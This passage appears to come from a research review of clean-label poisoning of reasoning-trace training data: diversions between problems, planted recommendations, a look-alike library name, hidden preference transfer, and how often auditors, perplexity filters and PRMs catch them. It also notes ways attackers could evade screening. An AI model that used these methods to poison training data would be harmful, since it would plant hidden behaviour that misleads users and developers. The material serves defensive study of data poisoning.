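In a decomposed poison, as Foerster and colleagues call it, some samples link factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others link Fibonacci to Lucas, and others link Lucas to Mersenne. No sample goes directly from factorials to Mersenne numbers. The attacker hopes the trained model will follow the links in order and end up far from the question, although nobody reading a single sample could see the whole route.

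They added up to 70 samples per link, 210 in all, to the 1,000 clean samples of s1K and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then tested it on 400 questions, 100 on each problem, using values of *x* that were not in the training data. The 64% diversion rate mentioned earlier (63.75% exactly) came from the largest poisoned set. Leaving out the Mersenne questions, which have no onward link, they put the rate at 85%. Ten samples per link had no effect.

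The model rarely followed more than one link. With the largest set, 3% of factorial questions ended on Lucas numbers and none reached Mersenne numbers. The poisoned traces also contained a short string of meaningless characters where the new problem began, because Foerster and colleagues had found that it strengthened the effect. Without the string, the share of diverted traces dropped to 50%. A developer could find a repeated string like this with a text search.

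Final answers changed much less than traces did. Of these answers, 14% addressed the wrong problem and 68% were correct. The model trained on the smallest poisoned set never diverted and got 73% right. In tests of general ability, the poisoned model matched a clean one on two standard benchmarks and solved 10 of 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, compared with 13 for the clean model.

### Why most answers survived

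One explanation Foerster and colleagues give is that the model sometimes corrects itself, noticing that the problem has changed and reasoning its way back to the original. However, they counted only 17 of 680 traces in which the model openly debated which problem to solve. In one of those, it considered whether the question concerned factorials or Fibonacci numbers and then solved the wrong one. Self-correction within the trace also can't explain the gap between 63.75% and 14%, because the 63.75% includes only traces that ended on the wrong problem.

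Their other explanation, a disconnect between the trace and the answer, fits the results better. Every poisoned sample paired a diverted trace with the correct answer to the original question. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that training on such samples should teach the model to write the diversion and then ignore it. Reasoning models also use special markers to separate the trace from the answer, and the marker that opens the answer seemed to switch the model back to the original problem. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the reasoning often changed direction at these. When Foerster and colleagues also put their own string of characters at the start of the answer, the share of answers to the wrong problem rose from 14% to 19.25%.

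They also gave up the clean label in the samples for the last link, replacing the correct answer with the answer to the other problem. On that link, 84% of test answers were wrong in the intended way, while the rate on the links that kept clean answers stayed at about 14%. Correct answers let a poisoned sample through an answer check, but they also seem to teach the model to answer correctly.

This limits attackers who want wrong answers to the questions in their poisoned samples. It limits attackers much less if their target questions appear nowhere in the dataset, because no training sample contains a clean answer to those questions.

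### Content that carries over to other topics

Chaudhari and colleagues designed Thought-Transfer for that situation. The attacker picks a few ordinary samples as carriers and a target topic that the dataset does not cover. A reasoning model answers questions on the target topic, writing traces that show the behaviour the attacker wants, and the attacker combines these with the carriers' traces. The simpler method adds the target-topic trace to the end of the carrier's trace with a bridging sentence. The more careful one has a language model rewrite the two as a single trace that keeps the carrier's answer.

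In one carrier, the question is which of three reactants is best for a chemical coupling reaction. The merged trace compares choosing reagents that protect a reaction to protecting research data online, then returns to the chemistry and reaches the right answer.

Chaudhari and colleagues used the same setup in all the main experiments as in the invented-textbook attack described earlier, altering 10 of s1K's 1,000 traces and using organic chemistry problems as the carriers. They asked each trained model 100 new questions on the target topic. The textbook attack succeeded 79% of the time with merged traces and 78.7% with concatenated ones.

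Planting a false belief was harder. The poisoned traces claimed that only benzene-like structures have aromaticity, a kind of stability found in some ring-shaped molecules. This worked on 43% of questions with merged traces and 34.3% with concatenated ones. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false claim competes with correct chemistry the model learned in pretraining.

The effect also crossed subjects. With chemistry carriers, the model recommended a particular commercial VPN (a service that encrypts internet traffic) on 69% of questions about online privacy. A claim that VPNs give complete anonymity appeared on only 22%. The highest rate came from a separate experiment on code, with 200 poisoned samples among 20,000. When asked for a program that collects data from web pages, the model imported an unverified library 98% of the time. The library's name differs from the standard one's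 by one character, so if an attacker published malicious code under that name, users could install it without noticing.

The textbook and aromaticity poisons never appeared in answers to questions outside the target topic, so a developer who tested the model on other subjects would see nothing odd. Benchmark scores also rose. Fine-tuning with the VPN recommendation raised the model's accuracy from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500 and from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

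Extra thinking did not reliably remove the effect. The success rate of planted recommendations stayed near 80% however many tokens the model could use for reasoning. The false belief weakened by 12 points as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then came back at 4,096 and above. Fine-tuning on clean data barely changed the result, from 81% to 80%.

Together, the two attacks suggest that poisoned traces can change what a model adds to its answers more easily than they can change its answers to questions with one right solution. An attacker also has the least need for a false step when the goal is to add something to an answer.

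### What a verifier could still find

The argument against verifiers depends on what these poisons contain. Most include a claim that someone could check, but a tool that looks only at the reasoning may lack the knowledge to check it.

| Poison | Checkable falsehood | Break in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion between maths problems | The claim that the two problems are equivalent | A full solution to another problem |
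| Invented textbook | The book's existence | Slight, because the trace is also about chemistry |
| Aromaticity | A claim that contradicts standard chemistry | Slight |
| VPN recommendation | None needed | Privacy advice in a chemistry trace |
| VPN anonymity | A claim that ignores cookies and other tracking | Privacy advice in a chemistry trace |
| Look-alike library | The library's name | Web-scraping code in other programming tasks |

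The diversions contain the most detectable errors. Their links state equivalences that are plainly false, since factorials are not Fibonacci numbers. In many samples the end of the trace also contradicts the answer. If *x* is 15 or more, the factorial and Fibonacci products both leave a remainder of 0, so the trace's conclusion matches the answer on that link. But no Lucas number is divisible by 5, so the Lucas product never leaves 0. Mersenne numbers are all odd, so their product is odd, while the Lucas product is even from the third term on. On two of the three links, a correctly solved second problem therefore ends in a number that differs from the sample's stated answer. A script that compared the trace's conclusion with the final answer could flag these samples without a PRM.

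The attacker could not easily make the diversion smaller, either. Foerster and colleagues first tried inserting only the linking sentence, in up to 40 traces per pair of problems and later with 50 different wordings, but the model showed no poisoned behaviour. The attack worked only when a long stretch of the other problem's solution followed the link, which gives a verifier far more text to flag.

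A diversion that produces wrong answers will generally leave a flaw of this kind in the reasoning. Switching problems changes the model's answer only if the two problems have different answers. In that case, any claim that they are equivalent is false, and a trace without that claim switches problems without giving a reason. The flaw can still be subtle. Foerster and colleagues also linked problems about lists of numbers, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence and finding the fewest items to remove to leave an increasing list. The second answer is the length of the list minus the first, so a sound solution often works out one on the way to the other. A verifier would have to notice that the subtraction is missing.

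This reasoning does not apply to an attacker who only wants to waste computation. To find the expected sum of two dice, a model can add 3.5 and 3.5, or it can list all 36 outcomes. Both methods are correct, and a model that learned to prefer long detours would use more computation without making any mistakes. Foerster and colleagues use the dice to illustrate how a model could get stuck in a detour, but they designed their poisons to change the problem.

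Thought-Transfer's falsehoods are harder to check. A strong model should flag the claim about aromaticity as wrong if it checks that sentence by itself. The textbook is harder because a verifier can't infer from the reasoning whether a book exists, and a model may not recognise the title of a real one. A developer could look up the title and the library's name in a catalogue or package index, but step verifiers trained on mathematics do not learn to check facts about the world.

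Only the VPN recommendation supports the argument directly, because it needs no false statement. It worked on 69% of questions. Its only visible fault is that privacy advice is irrelevant to a chemistry trace. An LLM auditor told to look for irrelevant tangents could in principle notice that, though auditors have so far had trouble with merged traces.

Attackers can remove even this fault by accepting less reach. A sentence recommending a VPN would look ordinary in a trace about securing a home network. The poison would show only across the whole dataset, as the same brand recurring, and counting brand names would find it more easily than a step verifier would. Foerster and colleagues describe a similar possibility for political opinions, where an attacker splits an extreme conclusion into mild claims that each hold up and spreads them over many samples. Neither attack team tested poisons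 like these.

### Influence with nothing visible in any sample

In a more extreme version of the argument, no sample contains a false step, a break or any planted content that a reader could find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model give brief answers to Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, while a system prompt told it to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They then used word patterns and a language-model judge to discard every answer that seemed to refer to the target. One sample that survived in the pro-UK data converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, which a verifier would be right to pass.

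Models trained on the remaining answers still favoured the target. When GPT-4.1 was the student and Google's Gemma-3 the teacher, the student named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourites. After a judge with a full description of the attack filtered the data again, the rate was 66%. None of the four filters in the main comparison flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, and the simpler filters flagged about as many clean samples as poisoned ones.

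This shows that inspecting samples one by one can fail completely, but the setting is far from poisoned reasoning traces. The data consisted of short answers, and in most experiments the teacher had written all of them. Success also depended on the proportion of poisoned data. Two thousand poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that clean data dilutes the effect. Open-ended requests carried the effect much better than more constrained ones. A maths problem is constrained in that it has only one right answer, though a long trace leaves more room for choices of wording than a short reply.

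Some evidence suggests that reasoning traces can carry a hidden preference too. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour a particular animal and had it write reasoning for grade-school maths and common-sense questions. After filtering out references to the animal, they trained the same base model on 10,000 samples from each task. The student showed little of the preference on ordinary questions about animals and more when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their proposed defence compares how the model's weights change after training on several datasets from the same teacher, without examining the text.

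Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that such transfer is dependable. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that hidden transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of those matrices and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Egan and colleagues used a single small LoRA size throughout, so their results do not show whether their effect has the same limits. Draganov and colleagues found transfer between models from different developers, so their effect does not depend on the teacher and student sharing starting weights and may work differently.

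For now, this is mainly a reason to distrust a dataset whose author controlled the model that wrote every trace. None of these experiments shows that an attacker could get the same result by altering 1% of somebody else's traces. Thought-Transfer did work at that rate, but its poisoned traces contain text that a careful reader could flag.

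## How many poisoned traces auditors have caught

Two research groups have tested whether a strong language model can find clean-label poison in reasoning data before training. Both used LLM auditors that gave each trace a single verdict. The auditors often caught crude poisons, but they flagged the subtlest ones hardly more often than clean traces. Nobody appears to have published a test of a trained PRM, or any other tool that judges steps one by one, on a poisoned training set. The closest work tests step verifiers on other kinds of faulty reasoning, much of it from attacks on models already in use.

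### Diverted traces

Foerster and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 each sample's question, trace and answer together and asked whether the reasoning had any logical inconsistency or break in its flow. The model returned yes or no and a one-sentence description of any flaw. The researchers ran this check on 210 clean samples from s1K and 210 samples from each of three poisoned sets.

All three sets contain diversions from one problem to another. One set uses the products of factorials, Fibonacci numbers and so on from the main experiment. Another uses problems about intervals, such as meetings in a calendar. The tasks are to find the largest group of meetings that don't overlap, the fewest to cancel so that none overlap, the number of rooms needed, and the fewest moments such that every meeting includes at least one. The third set uses problems about lists of numbers, such as finding the longest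 increasing subsequence.

| Samples | Share flagged | Average time per call | Test traces diverted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.9% | 55 seconds | |
| Number products | 98.6% | 29 seconds | 64% |
| Intervals | 63.8% | 57 seconds | 41% |
| Subsequences | 66.8% | 42 seconds | 36% |

The false positive rate in the top row is 43.9%, and an auditor that flagged samples at random at that rate would catch 43.9% of the poison. DeepSeek-R1 beat that by 55 points on the number products but by only 20 and 23 points on the other two sets. With 210 samples in each group, chance could move those smaller margins by about nine points either way, so the auditor did better than random flagging on those sets, but not by much. It answered only yes or no, so a developer could not move a threshold to trade some detection for fewer false alarms.

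Some of the clean samples probably had flaws, since dataset builders accept traces with mistakes and detours. When the goal is to detect poisoning, a flag on such a trace is a false positive, even if the auditor found a real error.

### Why one set was easy

The number products were easy to catch because their claimed equivalences are plainly false. DeepSeek-R1 spent about half as long on these samples as on the clean ones, perhaps because it found the flaw early and stopped.

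Foerster and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the other two sets to problems that are confusing to read and hard to tell apart. Different questions about the same meetings can have the same answer. Suppose three meetings run from 9:00 to 11:00, from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 11:30 to 13:00. The largest group without an overlap has two meetings, the three meetings need two rooms, and two moments (such as 10:30 and 12:30) are enough for every meeting to include at least one. Only the number of meetings to cancel to remove every overlap is different, at one.

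Some of these agreements are coincidences, but others can be proved. The largest group of meetings without an overlap always has the same size as the smallest set of moments that touches every meeting, provided that meetings sharing an endpoint count as overlapping. The number of rooms isn't linked to either in this way. An auditor therefore can't reject a claimed equivalence just because the two problems sound different. It has to know or work out which equivalences hold.

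A legitimate solution may also pass through a neighbouring problem, as it does with the subsequence problems, and a poisoned trace can contain many of the same steps and omit only the return to the original question. Foerster and colleagues had this trouble when they measured the attack. They used another DeepSeek model to identify which problem each trace ended on, but it made so many mistakes on the interval and subsequence sets that they had to read almost every trace by hand.

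The poison that was easiest to catch was also the most effective, as the last column of the table shows. The rates in that column come from models trained on the largest version of each set. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the short linking sentences between the number problems worked better than the long-winded ones between the interval problems. If links had to be blunt to be effective, screening would have an advantage. Three sets are too few to establish that, and the other group's results are evidence against it.

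### Sorting the complaints

Because DeepSeek-R1 flagged so many clean samples, Foerster and colleagues tried to separate harmless complaints from suspicious ones. They gave the model all of its one-sentence complaints about 210 clean and 210 poisoned samples, and asked it to group them by underlying cause and count each group. The paper's text and a caption name different poisoned sets, but the groups are clearly about subsequences.

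DeepSeek-R1 returned 20 groups of complaints. The largest, with 42 complaints, was "incorrect calculations or conclusions". Three others were about incorrect handling of longest increasing subsequences (35), dynamic programming or algorithmic problems (30), and bitonic subsequences, which rise and then fall (20). Another was about contradictions in reasoning (28). Foerster and colleagues concluded that someone who did not already know what the poison was would struggle to pick out the relevant groups. A group of complaints about subsequences could just mean that the teacher model was weak on that topic.

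The counts are rough. They add up to 331, but the auditor's flag rates imply only about 230 complaints, one per flagged sample. DeepSeek-R1 may have put some complaints in several groups or miscounted.

The result is also less discouraging than their conclusion suggests. Five of the groups are about a particular kind of subsequence problem, and together they contain 105 complaints. A developer who found that many complaints about one family of puzzles in a general mathematics and science dataset would have good reason to inspect those samples. But this clue was unusually strong in the test, because half of the samples were poisoned and all of the poison was on one topic. If an attacker altered 10 traces in 1,000, at most ten complaints would come from poisoned samples, while more than 400 would come from clean ones at DeepSeek-R1's false positive rate.

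### Planted content

Chaudhari and colleagues tested their auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on traces with planted content, such as the textbook and VPN recommendations. It scored each trace from 1 (least consistent) to 10 (most consistent). Its instructions were general because a real defender would not know what the attacker had planted. It had to flag irrelevant tangents but ignore any side branch that someone might sensibly explore, even an inefficient one.

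The test used 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. The poisoned ones were organic chemistry samples with the planted content either concatenated or merged.

| Screen | Clean traces removed | Poisoned traces removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict threshold | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, looser threshold | 14% | 41% of concatenated, 18% of merged |
| Perplexity filter | 18% | 15% |

The groups are so small that a few traces either way would change the results noticeably. The differences between 4% and 2% at the strict threshold, and between 18% of merged traces and 14% of clean ones, could easily be chance. The 41% for concatenated poison is a real result, roughly three times the false positive rate.

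The jump from 2% to 14% probably comes from the scoring scale. With only ten possible scores, many traces share the same score, so moving the threshold by one can remove a large batch. A developer could get finer control by running the auditor several times on each trace and averaging the scores, but this would take several times as much compute.

Concatenated traces scored lower than clean ones for both the textbook and the VPN targets. Merged traces scored clearly lower only for the VPN. Merged poison was much harder to tell from clean data when the planted content was also about chemistry. Chaudhari and colleagues don't say which target the table's percentages refer to, but the context suggests the textbook. If so, the auditor probably did somewhat better on merged VPN poison than the table shows, since privacy advice stands out in a chemistry trace.

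Merging takes only one extra language model call per sample, and the merged poison worked at least as well as the concatenated poison. An attacker therefore has no reason to use the concatenated version, which the auditor catches.

### What the clean traces were

In the Gemini test, all the poisoned traces were about organic chemistry, while the clean traces came from physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. The auditor's scores could therefore differ between the two groups because of subject matter alone.

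The difference in subject could bias the results in either direction. Solving a crossword involves a lot of guessing and backtracking, so an auditor may give sound crossword traces low scores, which would raise the false positive rate and make the screen look worse than it is. But if Gemini gives chemistry traces lower scores because they are harder to follow, some of the detections are caused by the subject rather than the poison, and the screen looks better than it is. A fair test would score the same chemistry traces before and after the attacker altered them. This problem affects the comparison between concatenated and merged poison less, since both kinds started from chemistry traces.

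The DeepSeek-R1 test has a similar weakness. The clean samples covered a mixture of subjects from s1K, while each poisoned set had only four closely related problems. The poisoned traces also came from a different source, a 32-billion-parameter model that Foerster and colleagues had fine-tuned on s1K. That model presumably makes ordinary mistakes on interval and subsequence problems. If so, some of the flags counted in the 63.8% and 66.8% were for those mistakes and would have appeared without any poisoning. Running the auditor on the same model's unaltered solutions to the same problems would have shown whether this happened.

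### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter is much cheaper than an auditor because it needs only one pass of a language model over each trace, with no written output. For a trace of *T* tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where *p* is the probability that the filter's language model gives to each token. Fluent text scores low, and the filter removes traces that score above a threshold.

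Chaudhari and colleagues found that the perplexity scores of poisoned and clean traces overlapped heavily, so the filter was not useful. This is probably because a language model wrote the planted passages, which makes them about as fluent as the text around them. Perplexity is also averaged over the whole trace, so a short passage has little effect on it even if it reads oddly. Suppose the average of −log *p* in a 5,000-token trace is 0.50, which gives a perplexity of 1.65. If the attacker rewrites 200 of the tokens and their average doubles to 1.00, the perplexity rises only to 1.68. Ordinary traces on different subjects probably differ by far more than that.

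Tests on other kinds of data gave similar results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned text, none of them reasoning traces, and their clean counterparts through filters that developers use to clean training data. The share of text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions, and in some cases more of the poisoned text survived. Perplexity filtering made a small difference on one set, reviews with a rare word as the trigger, where it lowered the share of poisoned text that survived by 3.4 points. Perplexity filters suit this kind of poison because a rare word is improbable wherever it appears.

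### Step verifiers on other faulty reasoning

One published test runs a trained PRM on reasoning from models under attack, though not on training data. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,155 reasoning chains, some with ordinary mistakes and some from four kinds of attack. Human annotators marked the faulty steps and sorted them into nine types. On a benchmark of 450 of these chains, the researchers compared how often two tools identified the exact first faulty step. One was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The other was a "monitor", a general language model that judges each new step after reading it along with all the earlier ones, using a prompt that lists the nine error types.

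| Error type | Qwen PRM | Gemini 3 Flash with the list | Gemini 3 Flash without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Goal deviation | 88% | 98% | 30% |
| Logical fallacy | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| Calculation error | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Premature conclusion | 48% | 92% | 44% |
| Missing constraints | 22% | 42% | 40% |
| All nine types | 68.0% | 87.1% | 63.1% |

These rates count only cases where a tool found the exact faulty step, so each tool would probably flag a larger share of faulty chains at some step. The PRM raised false alarms on 3.63% of 193 clean chains from ProcessBench, and the monitor on 1.04%.

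The row for goal deviation, in which the reasoning drifts away from the question, matters most for poisoned traces. The PRM scored 88% on it, compared with near chance on redundant steps in PRMBench. But most of the goal deviations in the collection came from BadChain, an attack that puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt to push the model towards a wrong answer. Typically, an extra step multiplies the correct result by some number. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a defence that retrains the model instead of screening its data, uses an example like this. The extra step makes the solution wrong, so a PRM has an error to find, and a simple answer check would remove the sample anyway. A redundant or planted step that leaves the solution correct gives the PRM no such error to find.

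The two Gemini columns are more useful to someone writing instructions for an LLM auditor. Gemini 3 Flash located 30% of goal deviations without the list and 98% with it. The list also raised a Qwen model from 34% to 90%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did well either way. Some models seem able to detect that reasoning has drifted from its goal but don't report this as an error unless the prompt names it as one. DeepSeek-R1's instructions in the diversion test mentioned breaks in the flow of reasoning but not irrelevant content, so a prompt that named both might have improved its results.

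The nearest thing to a step verifier built for poisoned reasoning is a firewall that checks a model's output before anyone uses it. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, then give a verdict on the trace. They trained on 4,000 traces that imitate three families of attack, along with benign ones, and tested on 4,100 others. Under their main score, a verdict earns credit only if every step label in the trace is also right. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored between 91.0 and 95.0 on the three families, while a 20-billion-parameter model without this training scored between 32.2 and 42.2. The larger model scored between 73.8 and 78.4 on individual steps, so the main score understates how useful a general model would be for a screen that needs only one correct flag per trace.

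A defender would have to train a verifier on poisoned traces, but that may not limit it to one kind of attack. Guo and colleagues report that verifiers trained on some of the attack families also worked on families absent from their training data. However, all three families share the feature that matters, a step that does not follow from what came before. A VPN recommendation in a chemistry trace doesn't follow from anything either, so a verifier that checks whether each step has support might flag it where a correctness score would not, though nobody has tried this.

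In the same test, with suitable instructions, OpenAI's newer general model GPT-5.6 Terra scored above 99 on all three families and made almost no mistakes on the benign traces. This suggests that the rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models, may be out of date. But the TraceGuard data are probably easier to judge than real poisoned traces. When Guo and colleagues built the dataset, they kept only traces whose step labels two frontier models approved, then removed by hand any with subtle flaws. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes the cases on which strong models disagree. An attacker with access to the same models would keep those cases and discard the rest.

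Nobody appears to have repeated either of the direct tests with a newer auditor. Doing so would take little compute, since the diversion test needed only 840 calls.

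## How often sound reasoning is flagged, and what that costs

DeepSeek-R1 flagged 43.9% of the clean traces in the diversion test. Some probably contained real mistakes, but Foerster and colleagues argue that such traces are still valuable as training data. A verifier can also flag clean traces that contain no error, because they use an unusual method or skip a step. The developer loses a usable sample either way. A more accurate verifier would flag fewer of the valid but unfamiliar traces and more of the traces with real mistakes.

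### Why good traces look faulty

The pens problem illustrates the main causes of sound reasoning being flagged. Ana buys 17 boxes of 6 pens, and Ben buys the same plus 40 loose pens. The lines below are invented.

| What the trace does | Example | Is anything false? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a mistake | "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, that's 102." | Yes, for one sentence |
| Abandons an attempt | "Let p be the price of a pen. No, the question gives no prices." | No, but the step leads nowhere |
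| Checks again | "Try 2 boxes: 52 − 12 = 40. Same answer." | No |
| Uses an unusual method | "Whatever Ana has, Ben has 40 more." | No |
| Skips steps | "Ben has 142, so the difference is 40." | No |

Under the minimum rule, a PRM that scores correctness would reject the whole trace in the top row because of a mistake that the trace corrects in its next sentence.

This kind of correction is usually called *backtracking*. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason from evidence to the best explanation, defines backtracking as explicitly identifying an error or flaw and changing direction, and counts comparisons between two valid approaches separately. A screen would benefit from the same distinction, because backtracking usually means that something earlier in the trace was wrong, while comparing valid approaches does not.

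PRM research often excludes backtracking. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) limits its main text to reasoning without backtracking, and notes that otherwise a later step may correct an earlier mistake. An appendix sketches an extension that represents the reasoning as a graph, where each node is a result and its parents are the results it depends on. The solver adds, changes or deletes nodes as it works, and the graph contains an error only if some node is false or doesn't follow from its parents. When the solver replaces 112 with 102, the graph no longer contains that error.

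A screen could go further and judge only the results that the final answer depends on. It would then stop rejecting traces for corrected mistakes and dead ends. It would still catch an uncorrected 112, and it would catch a diversion that never returns to the question, because nothing in the trace would support the stated answer. But it would miss a VPN recommendation in a side branch of a chemistry trace, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Thought-Transfer hides its content in the kind of passage that a tolerant screen ignores, so some false positives are unavoidable if a screen checks those passages.

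Some PRM developers are moving the other way. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to correct step labels. The model judges whether a step is correct in itself, even if later reasoning reaches the right answer, and treats later reflection or revision as a sign that the step was flawed. A PRM trained on these labels should be better at finding false steps that cancel out, but should also flag more traces that fix their own mistakes.

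### Mistakes worth keeping

Some researchers deliberately train models on mistakes followed by corrections, and a perfect step verifier would flag every such sample. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which each incorrect step was followed directly by a marker and the correction. This training improved performance on simple reasoning tasks, though only in models of 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) builds a similar dataset and uses a training objective meant to avoid teaching the model to make the mistakes itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this safeguard because its loss treats the wrong step like any other text.

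How much backtracking helps is less certain. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) treats it as a trade-off, and uses two structured games to compare models trained on search traces with models trained only on correct solutions. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their internal activations instead of in text. On 32% of questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another, and its accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. This is only a correlation, and it may not hold for written traces.

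A step verifier is the wrong tool for hard problems if a developer wants to keep traces with corrected or harmless mistakes. A perfect verifier would reject the 51.8% of right-answer Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that contain a wrong step. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM has a detection rate of 55.2% and a false alarm rate of 17.0% on Omni-MATH. If it does as well on flawed solutions with right answers as on flawed solutions in general, it would flag at least 37% of all right-answer solutions (0.518 × 0.552 + 0.482 × 0.170), even if no attacker had altered the data.

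### False alarms on valid solutions

ProcessBench also shows how often verifiers reject sound solutions. The false alarm rates below follow from the accuracies that *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists for many verifiers.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 13.6% | 19.1% |
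| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.6% | 9.6% | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2.1% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1% | 37.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% |

Nearly every verifier raises more false alarms on harder problems. Qwen's larger PRM finds more errors than the smaller one, but it also rejects more sound solutions on the three harder sets. Skywork's false-alarm rates are so high that its cut-off probably suits other data.

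DeepSeek-R1 never flagged more than 19.1% of the sound ProcessBench solutions here, but it flagged 43.9% of the clean s1K traces. The difference has several plausible causes. The ProcessBench solutions are far shorter, and experts had confirmed they were sound. The prompt in the diversion test also included a question about breaks in the flow of reasoning, which are common in long traces.

A verifier's own problem-solving ability also limits its accuracy. Feng and colleagues had each model try to solve the ProcessBench problems, then compared its verdicts on those it solved and those it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it couldn't. A verifier is therefore likely to have trouble with an unusual method on a hard problem.

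In a harsher test from the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 64 solutions to each of 14 difficult competition problems and then judged whether each was correct. Of the 896 solutions, 107 were correct, and it rejected 70 of those, or 65%. It also rejected 79% of the wrong solutions, so its verdicts were only a little better than random flagging. On one problem, it accepted just one of 34 correct solutions. These figures assume that a row labelled "difficulty" in the paper counts correct solutions, which fits the label. Feng and colleagues chose hard problems to study how often the model accepts wrong solutions, so the rates are worse than a whole dataset would produce. Some of the rejected solutions with right answers may also have had real flaws.

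### PRMs on the output of reasoning models

Reasoning models write differently from the models whose solutions most PRMs learned from. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) shows several models' solutions to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. NuminaMath-7B, a standard maths model, groups the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each, adds 100 for no reason, and reaches the wrong answer, 50, in six tidy steps. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, finds the correct answer, −50, by the same grouping, then stops to ask whether it is correct, tries shorter versions of the sum and considers other methods before finally answering −50.

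To see whether a PRM helps such models, Dontsov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide seven models as they wrote. At each step, the model produced five possible continuations, each running to the next blank line. The PRM scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the next part of the solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with a single unguided attempt and then with the PRM.

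| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
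| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

With the PRM, the four standard maths models improved on every benchmark, but the three reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases. Most of the drops are under three points and could each be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that the PRM failed to help than that it did harm. In the ninth case, the DeepSeek model gained more than 17 points on OlympiadBench, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that PRMs consistently fail to improve reasoning models.

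Reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. DeepSeekMath-7B was trained with it but does not write long deliberations, and it gained as much as the others.

Feng and colleagues got a similar result with whole solutions. They used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to pick the best of up to 64 solutions from one of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. On two years of AIME problems, the PRM's picks always scored within one problem in 30 of a majority vote. With 64 attempts at each problem, QwQ-32B found the right answer at least once for 28 of the 30 problems from 2025, but the PRM chose a right answer for only 23.

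Neither experiment measures false positives directly. A reasoning model can also recover from a poor step, so choosing better steps may not help much even if the PRM's scores are accurate. But that wouldn't explain why the PRM picked wrong solutions when correct ones were available.

### Whether formatting is to blame

Dontsov and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the PRM, starting with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's activations. They recorded the PRM's activations at each of its 28 layers on 12,000 steps from each model's solutions, then fitted a probe at each layer to predict the PRM's final score. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that the probe predicts.

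For steps from standard models, R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network, but for steps from reasoning models it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Because early layers have done little processing of the text, Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM scores steps from reasoning models by shallow pattern matching.

They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Each had 32,768 features, 60 of them active for any token. At layer 15, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on reasoning models' text, *a_R*, with its average on standard models' text, *a_S*:

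score = a_R / (a_R + a_S)

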